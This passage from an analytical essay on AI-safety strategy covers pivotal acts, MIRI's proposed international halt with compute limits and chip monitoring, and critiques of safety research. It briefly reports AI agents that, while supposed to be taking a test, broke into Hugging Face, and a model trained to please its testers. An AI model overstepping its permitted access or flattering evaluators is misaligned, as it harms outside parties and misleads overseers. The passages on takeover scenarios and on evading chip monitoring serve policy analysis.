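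Christiano also thinks Yudkowsky underestimates how strongly governments would react. An AI laboratory that can force every country to give up its powerful computers can force them to do anything else too, so states will correctly see it as a threat to their existence, even if it intends only that one policy. He doubts that a laboratory could prepare such a takeover in secret.

In an earlier online discussion of this problem, one participant suggested that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, might make an emergency pact with Singapore. A sceptic thought the major powers would be tempted to seize the AGI and its team from such a small country, especially after the AGI had destroyed other people's valuable property. Another participant replied that the major powers would be less tempted to threaten Singapore if its ally could find and melt arbitrary objects. This helps only if the AI is ready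 before the major powers find out about it.

Christiano admits that a worldwide agreement not to build powerful AI would be an unusual success. He thinks humanity may respond uselessly even if everyone agrees about the danger, and COVID-19 made him even less confident. But he still thinks an agreement is more likely than Yudkowsky's estimate of humanity's chances of survival implies. Somebody who gives humanity a 1% chance of surviving by any means has to be at least 99% sure that no agreement will save it. Christiano thinks being that sure requires a detailed knowledge of government that Yudkowsky doesn't seem to have.

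A slow takeoff has its own disadvantages. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* observes that a slow takeoff would give people time to test weaker AIs and involve governments, but that the process would be muddled and hard to control. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* adds that more groups would probably have powerful models. In the first row of the table, no project can overpower the rest, but there may be many more projects to restrain.

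*Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* proposes replacing "pivotal act" with "AI defense system". The new term leaves open what form the defence should take, but still requires an aligned AI strong enough to contribute to it.

### Consent and concentrated power

Wei Dai's objection about consent applies however fast AI advances. Most people wouldn't have trusted a small group to decide the future of the world, whatever the group promised. CEV was supposed to include everybody's wishes, but calculating what people would want isn't the same as asking them. A Task AI makes the problem more obvious, because its operators choose each task and nobody else can remove them.

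The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, sets a much higher standard. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. A secret project can't meet the first condition, since most scientists can't examine its work. It would also struggle to meet the second, because an act that relies on surprise has to begin before the public can discuss it.

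One could reply that every path to AGI concentrates power. If no careful group acts, a company or a government may get the same power by winning the race. Steven Byrnes similarly argued that some of the staff of an international project would be in a position to seize control. So critics who object that a pivotal act would give a few people too much power also have to show that some other route would give them less.

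This is a strong reply to people who would let the race continue, but a weaker one to those who want to stop it. A group carrying out a pivotal act would also need more power than an ordinary AI company has. Courts, competitors and governments can restrain such a company, at least for a while, but a pivotal act works only if they can't stop the group.

A second reply is that consent matters less when the alternative is extinction. If a building is on fire and the people inside are asleep, a neighbour may break down the door without permission. Almost everybody would presumably want to be saved from a catastrophic AI, even by people they wouldn't have elected. I find this convincing if the danger is certain and nothing else will work.

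The group would have to judge for itself whether the danger is real. Suppose it isn't, but ten groups could each carry out a pivotal act, and each independently has a 10% chance of believing the danger is real and acting. The chance that at least one of them acts is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65%. Even a well-meaning act could cause a war, since most of the world would know nothing about it until it happened.

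Critch's distinction between developing emergency weapons and letting AGI laboratories plan to use them offers a partial answer. Governments could agree in advance on when somebody may shut down another country's computers, and give the job to a body that isn't competing to build AGI. People accept that firefighters may break down doors because firefighters had that legal power before the fire. Such an agreement would provide some consent without a vote on every decision, but it requires the international cooperation that supporters of pivotal acts expect to fail.

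One supporter agreed that the situation creates an enormous moral hazard, but didn't conclude that nobody should act. This supporter wanted people to think seriously about how a group with such power could use it without a tragic result. A worldwide vote to settle every detail of the future at once wouldn't work. The group could instead do as little as possible and leave the larger decisions to everyone else, which was one reason for choosing a Task AI. Its operators would still have to give up their power when the job was done.

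### What each side has to assume

| Conclusion | What has to be true | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| A careful group should prepare a pivotal act | Institutions won't prevent a catastrophe in time; the group can gain a large lead, align its AI and be trusted to stop afterwards | Gradual progress that lets rivals keep up, or states that intervene first |
| AGI laboratories shouldn't even intend one (Critch) | Competitors would learn of the plan and race harder; enough outsiders would respond to evidence and help | Governments that ignore the evidence until it is too late |
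| No single act is needed (Christiano) | AI becomes useful well before it becomes dangerous; many people use it to reduce the risk | A sudden jump in capability, or people wasting the time they have |
| Nobody should build superintelligence without scientific consensus and public support (the Statement on Superintelligence) | Governments can hold back anyone who refuses to wait | One capable project that they can't find or stop |

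Both sides could be right about each other's weaknesses, in which case neither plan would work. Governments may be as ineffective as Yudkowsky fears, and perhaps no careful group will ever have the lead or the trust that a pivotal act requires.

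## An international halt in place of an AI-built rescue

In 2023 MIRI stopped looking for a careful group to build the first AGI and began trying to get governments to stop anyone from building it. MIRI explained the change in a January 2024 update, saying it expected to prioritize policy and public communication over research. In its May 2024 communications strategy, MIRI said its objective was to convince the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI systems worldwide.

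### Why MIRI changed its plan

MIRI had long thought that an aligned AI was a better hope of stopping other AI projects than a worldwide ban, because a ban would be so hard to get and enforce. By 2023 it had lost most of its confidence in that plan. Its own research programme had failed, the rest of the field had made little progress, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of the staff had expected. When MIRI polled most of its researchers that autumn, their median forecast was that AGI would arrive in nine years.

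Meanwhile, politics had gone better than expected. Yudkowsky's article in *TIME*, which called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, was the magazine's most visited page for a week. The heads of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. At a US Senate forum, Chuck Schumer opened by asking the guests, including MIRI's new chief executive Malo Bourgon, how likely AI was to end in doom.

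MIRI still thought policy work was "very unlikely to save us", but every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to succeed. If governments wouldn't agree to a halt, MIRI wanted them to at least build an "off switch", meaning the laws and equipment they would need to impose a halt later.

Lisa Thiergart, a member of MIRI's staff, disagreed. She thought that research was what MIRI did best, and that technical evidence would do more to persuade government advisers and AI companies than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. She didn't expect much regulation within three years. An outside commenter thought people might solve alignment within ten years, because only ten or twenty people had ever tried an original approach and many of them shared the same assumptions. Physicists had spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein showed that they didn't need it. The lack of variety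 is a good reason to fund more varied research, but that research won't help if somebody builds AGI before it succeeds.

Another commenter worried that if alignment seemed to go well for a few years, people might stop listening to MIRI about everything else, even if the progress wasn't real. A defender of the strategy accepted that it depended on nobody solving alignment in time, and would have been much less keen on government intervention otherwise.

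### The book's case against a careful builder

Yudkowsky and Soares took the argument to the general public in September 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They claim that a superintelligence built with anything like today's techniques and understanding would kill everyone, whoever built it. *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, in the book's online supplement, responds to the idea of letting the good guys win the race. It argues that an AI doesn't automatically adopt the preferences of the people around it, so good intentions don't help developers who can't control what their training produces. The supplement compares AI developers unfavourably with the operators at Chernobyl, who had a well-understood reactor and a safety manual, even though they ignored the manual.

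This rules out the Task AI as well as the Sovereign, at least for now. In 2017 Yudkowsky still thought a reformed DeepMind might save the world, but by 2025 he and Soares thought nobody had the knowledge such a project would need.

Clara Collier, reviewing the book in *Asterisk Magazine*, objected that its argument had barely changed since 2008, when Yudkowsky expected people to write AI by hand. Today's models learn from human writing and may absorb human values from it. A MIRI employee replied that the argument applies to any system that can do the great things people want from superintelligence, and that growing an AI instead of designing it makes alignment harder. The reply explains why MIRI still sees a danger, but doesn't show that the danger is close to certain.

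Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt. They work on MIRI's technical governance team, and their draft is the most detailed account of what the institute wants governments to do.

### What governments would ban

The United States and China would lead the agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but the rest of the world did not, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. The two countries would therefore form an executive council, which others could join later, and appoint the head of a technical body to run the system.

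The main limits apply to the number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model.

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> operations | No approval needed |
| Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> | The developer submits its code and data in advance, uses only approved methods, and needs written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| More than 10<sup>24</sup> | Banned, unless the technical body makes an exception, for instance for medical technology |
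| More than 10<sup>23</sup> spent on retraining a model that predates the agreement | Banned |

The proposal would ideally limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so it limits the number of operations used in training instead. The upper limit is deliberately low. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train its V3 model, and by mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit, which people could keep using under the proposal.

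Governments would also ban research into some topics, including better ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to spread training over many small sites, and designs for more efficient AI chips. Work on particular uses, such as drug discovery or self-driving cars, could continue.

### How they would find and watch the chips

Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can look for. Within 120 days, every group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in a declared building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few private individuals would be affected. Under optimistic assumptions, 16 H100s running at full capacity would take about a week to perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations and two years to perform 10<sup>24</sup>. Someone with a smaller, undeclared group could therefore reach the lower limit but would find the upper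 one impractical.

Satellites and electricity records make the largest data centres easy to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably also find sites with 10,000 H100 chips, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. To look for these small sites, governments would use sales records, police investigations and tips from staff. New chips are easier to track, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI processors and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to print them. Inspectors would track each new chip from the factory to a declared building, and countries outside the agreement would normally not receive any.

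Inside the building, inspectors have to distinguish running an old model, which is allowed, from training a new one. With 2025 methods, chips have to exchange far more data during training, so slow cables between them would prevent training but still allow old models to run. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure power use, and repeat some of the declared work to check that the results match. If they couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

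Research is harder to monitor than chips, but the authors estimate that the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers. Officials would interview them, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Anyone who reported a secret project could get asylum abroad with their family.

### How a country might cheat

Suppose a country has a million H100s and declares 99% of them. The 10,000 it hides could exceed the upper limit in little more than a day and perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about four months. A 99% complete inventory therefore isn't good enough, which is why the authors reject plans that would track only new chips or rely on owners to report their old ones voluntarily.

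The country could avoid notice by splitting the 10,000 chips among a hundred small sites. Those sites would have to train one model together over slow connections, so the proposed ban on research into distributed training matters as much as the search for chips.

If one country suspects another, it can ask for an inspection, and the inspectors must get access within 24 hours of the council's decision. But the council decides by consensus, so the United States or China, the two countries most able to cheat, could block an inspection of its own sites. The draft partly makes up for this by having the two countries each run their own intelligence effort, give asylum to the other's whistleblowers, and promise not to interfere with the other's satellites. These measures might be enough to detect a large project, but they are weaker than the inspections other countries would face.

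Scher and colleagues also considered whether keeping the chips was too risky. A country that broke the agreement could start at once if it had working chips, but might need ten years or more to rebuild if governments had destroyed the chips and the factories. They chose to keep the chips because people could go on using existing AI, and because they thought good monitoring and a willingness to enforce the rules would make up for the shorter warning.

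### What happens to a country that refuses

The proposal covers the question Yudkowsky put to Critch about countries that won't cooperate. Members would begin with trade sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these failed and there was credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence, any member could sabotage the project's computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. These measures could also be used against countries that never signed.

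A member could leave with a year's notice but would have to give up or disable its large groups of chips and its chipmaking equipment. The authors admit this requirement is hard to enforce. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

The proposal's examples of forceful prevention include the Stuxnet computer worm, which destroyed Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025. Iran had no nuclear weapons, but bombing a data centre in a country that has them could start a nuclear war. Members would promise not to treat a limited strike as aggression, but a country outside the agreement would have made no such promise. The proposal treats force as a last resort, in the hope that a clear threat will make it unnecessary. The halt still involves the coercion that people disliked in a pivotal act, but governments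 would control it under rules published beforehand.

Those governments might abuse the power. Under the draft, a country that attacks has to explain publicly what it is attacking and when it will stop, and it can't annex territory or overthrow a government. The council then reviews the attack, but its decisions need consensus, so the United States or China could probably block a finding against itself.

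Monitoring chips and researchers could also help a government oppress its own people. Scher and colleagues accept this, but think the race is worse because it may leave between one and ten people in control of an aligned superintelligence. This comparison is fair if the race would end that way, but less convincing to someone who expects several companies to build comparable AIs and compete.

### How long better algorithms leave

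Even if nobody cheats, better algorithms can make the limits useless. The authors cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. Suppose a dangerous AI would need 10<sup>26</sup> operations on the day governments sign. If progress continued at that rate, it would need only 10<sup>24</sup> after a little over four years, and a developer could build it without breaking the upper limit.

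The technical body could lower the limits each year, but it would have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips. The threshold would fall from 16 H100s to a single chip in about two and a half years, and then to the level of ordinary home computers. The authors don't know whether anyone could monitor home computers, and they think it would be wrong to try.

For this reason they also want to restrict research, although they dislike the idea. In the example, the limits would last for thirty years only if algorithms improved by less than about 17% a year. Thirty years is roughly how long iterated embryo selection would take to produce its first adult researchers. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about two years' worth of operations by itself. A completely different kind of AI might hardly need specialised chips.

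### What the time is for

A halt doesn't solve alignment, so somebody has to do that while it lasts. Under the draft, the halt has no end date and could last for decades. The suggested conditions for lifting it are that alignment researchers have years of success behind them and broadly agree on which methods work, that one closely watched international project is ready to proceed with care, and that there is good protection against misuse.

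Governments would struggle to know when those conditions held, since researchers might all agree on a method and be wrong. Soares's answer is to work on human enhancement or brain emulation instead of AGI during the halt. In a footnote to its 2024 update, MIRI says this carries much lower risks and that officials could tell much more easily whether it had worked. Testing whether people have become more intelligent is easier than testing whether a superintelligence is safe, but the enhanced people would still have to solve alignment.

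AI companies have suggested a shorter route, in which early AGIs do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues think this might work if the companies were much more cautious. But they think it would be an irresponsible gamble, partly because they share Yudkowsky's worry that an AGI able to solve alignment may already be dangerous. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they would rather prepare for a long halt and end it early.

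Carl Shulman would save the pause for later. He argues that people will tolerate only a limited amount of pausing, and that a pause will do more good when AI is closer to being dangerous. The draft replies that nobody can tell how close that is. Once somebody has trained a dangerous model, inspectors would also have to control what people do with it, which is much harder than stopping them from training it.

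### Safety researchers who made AI more capable

People who oppose a halt sometimes hope that safety research can stay ahead while AI companies carry on. In *What just happened?*, Ngo (2026) argues that researchers with this aim did a great deal to speed up the race.

His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train it to give more of the kind those people prefer. Christiano and others worked on it at OpenAI as a step towards supervising more advanced AI. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, argued for larger language models partly because safety researchers needed something to work on. Ngo believes Christiano opposed this. OpenAI then built WebGPT, a model that could search the internet, with the justification, among others, that looking things up would make it more honest. ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's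 code and used the feedback method. Its launch in 2022 brought billions of dollars into AI.

Ngo found the same pattern at two other companies. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, helped start DeepMind's first large language model and then led work on a chatbot trained with human feedback. Anthropic's first paper described building a general assistant as a way to study alignment, which meant its researchers were making a more capable AI.

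Some of these researchers also argued that faster progress now would make later progress slower and safer, since people would already have used up the easy improvements. Ngo noticed that they applied this argument to whatever they were working on, and always assumed that something else would limit AI progress later.

Christiano has defended his work. He thinks ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had only trained it on examples of good conversations. Ngo answers that OpenAI's testers preferred a small model trained with feedback to a model over a hundred times larger trained on examples. Beth Barnes, another safety researcher, points out that the small model had probably learned to please those particular testers.

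Ngo shows that safety researchers helped build the products, but not how much later somebody else would have built them. He doesn't claim to know whether the acceleration was bad overall, but he is confident that people who tend to bring about the opposite of what they intended shouldn't have great power. This counts against any plan that relies on a careful group to build AI first, because the group would have to trust its own reasons for going ahead.

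One commenter agreed with much of this but thought Ngo was asking for more than most people could manage. In early 2023 the commenter's research group chose not to publish its ideas for making language models more capable. It got almost no credit for this and struggled to keep staff and raise money. Daniel Kokotajlo, whom Ngo praises for his integrity, got people's attention partly because he had worked at OpenAI before criticising it. Ngo replied that a few leaders who behaved better would make it easier for others, and that a smaller community might achieve more.

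The head of an oversight research team at Anthropic defended continuing AI development. He suggested that companies could build one generation of AI after another while researchers made sure that each failed to take over. Ngo objected that nobody can measure how close a generation has come to taking over, so the plan can appear to be working until a takeover happens.

### Slowing down in 2026

MIRI still wants the halt, and its 2026 summary of the proposed agreement keeps the same upper limit on training.

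AI companies have shown how hard it is to stop voluntarily. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped the promise and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. If two companies with this policy are level, neither will pause.

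A serious accident can change a company's plans for a while. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents that were supposed to be taking a test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A commenter in the discussion of Ngo's posts expected such incidents to get the attention of chief executives and politicians, but doubted that companies would work as hard on dangers that are difficult to see. A halt is mostly meant to prevent those dangers.

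Laws have mostly let companies set the pace of AI development. California's SB 53, for example, makes AI developers follow safety plans that they write themselves, so a developer with a weak plan has little to comply with.

Ngo prefers the pause movement to the rest of the field because its members have been willing to criticise powerful companies. But he thinks they don't reliably distinguish policies that would slow AI from policies that would give someone dictatorial power. He also thinks that trying to make the US government take AGI much more seriously is likely to repeat old mistakes. One critic replied that governments are among the few bodies able to restrain a company like xAI, which safety researchers have hardly influenced.

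Ngo and this critic also disagree about China. Ngo thinks safety researchers treat a race between the United States and China as the natural outcome, and so dismiss the possibility that each country could regulate its own companies and trust the other to do the same. The critic pointed to the Cold War, in which the two sides came close to nuclear war over Cuba before they agreed to limit nuclear tests in 1963. The agreement MIRI's team drafted doesn't require the two governments to trust each other, but each would have to want a halt enough to let the other's inspectors into its data centres.
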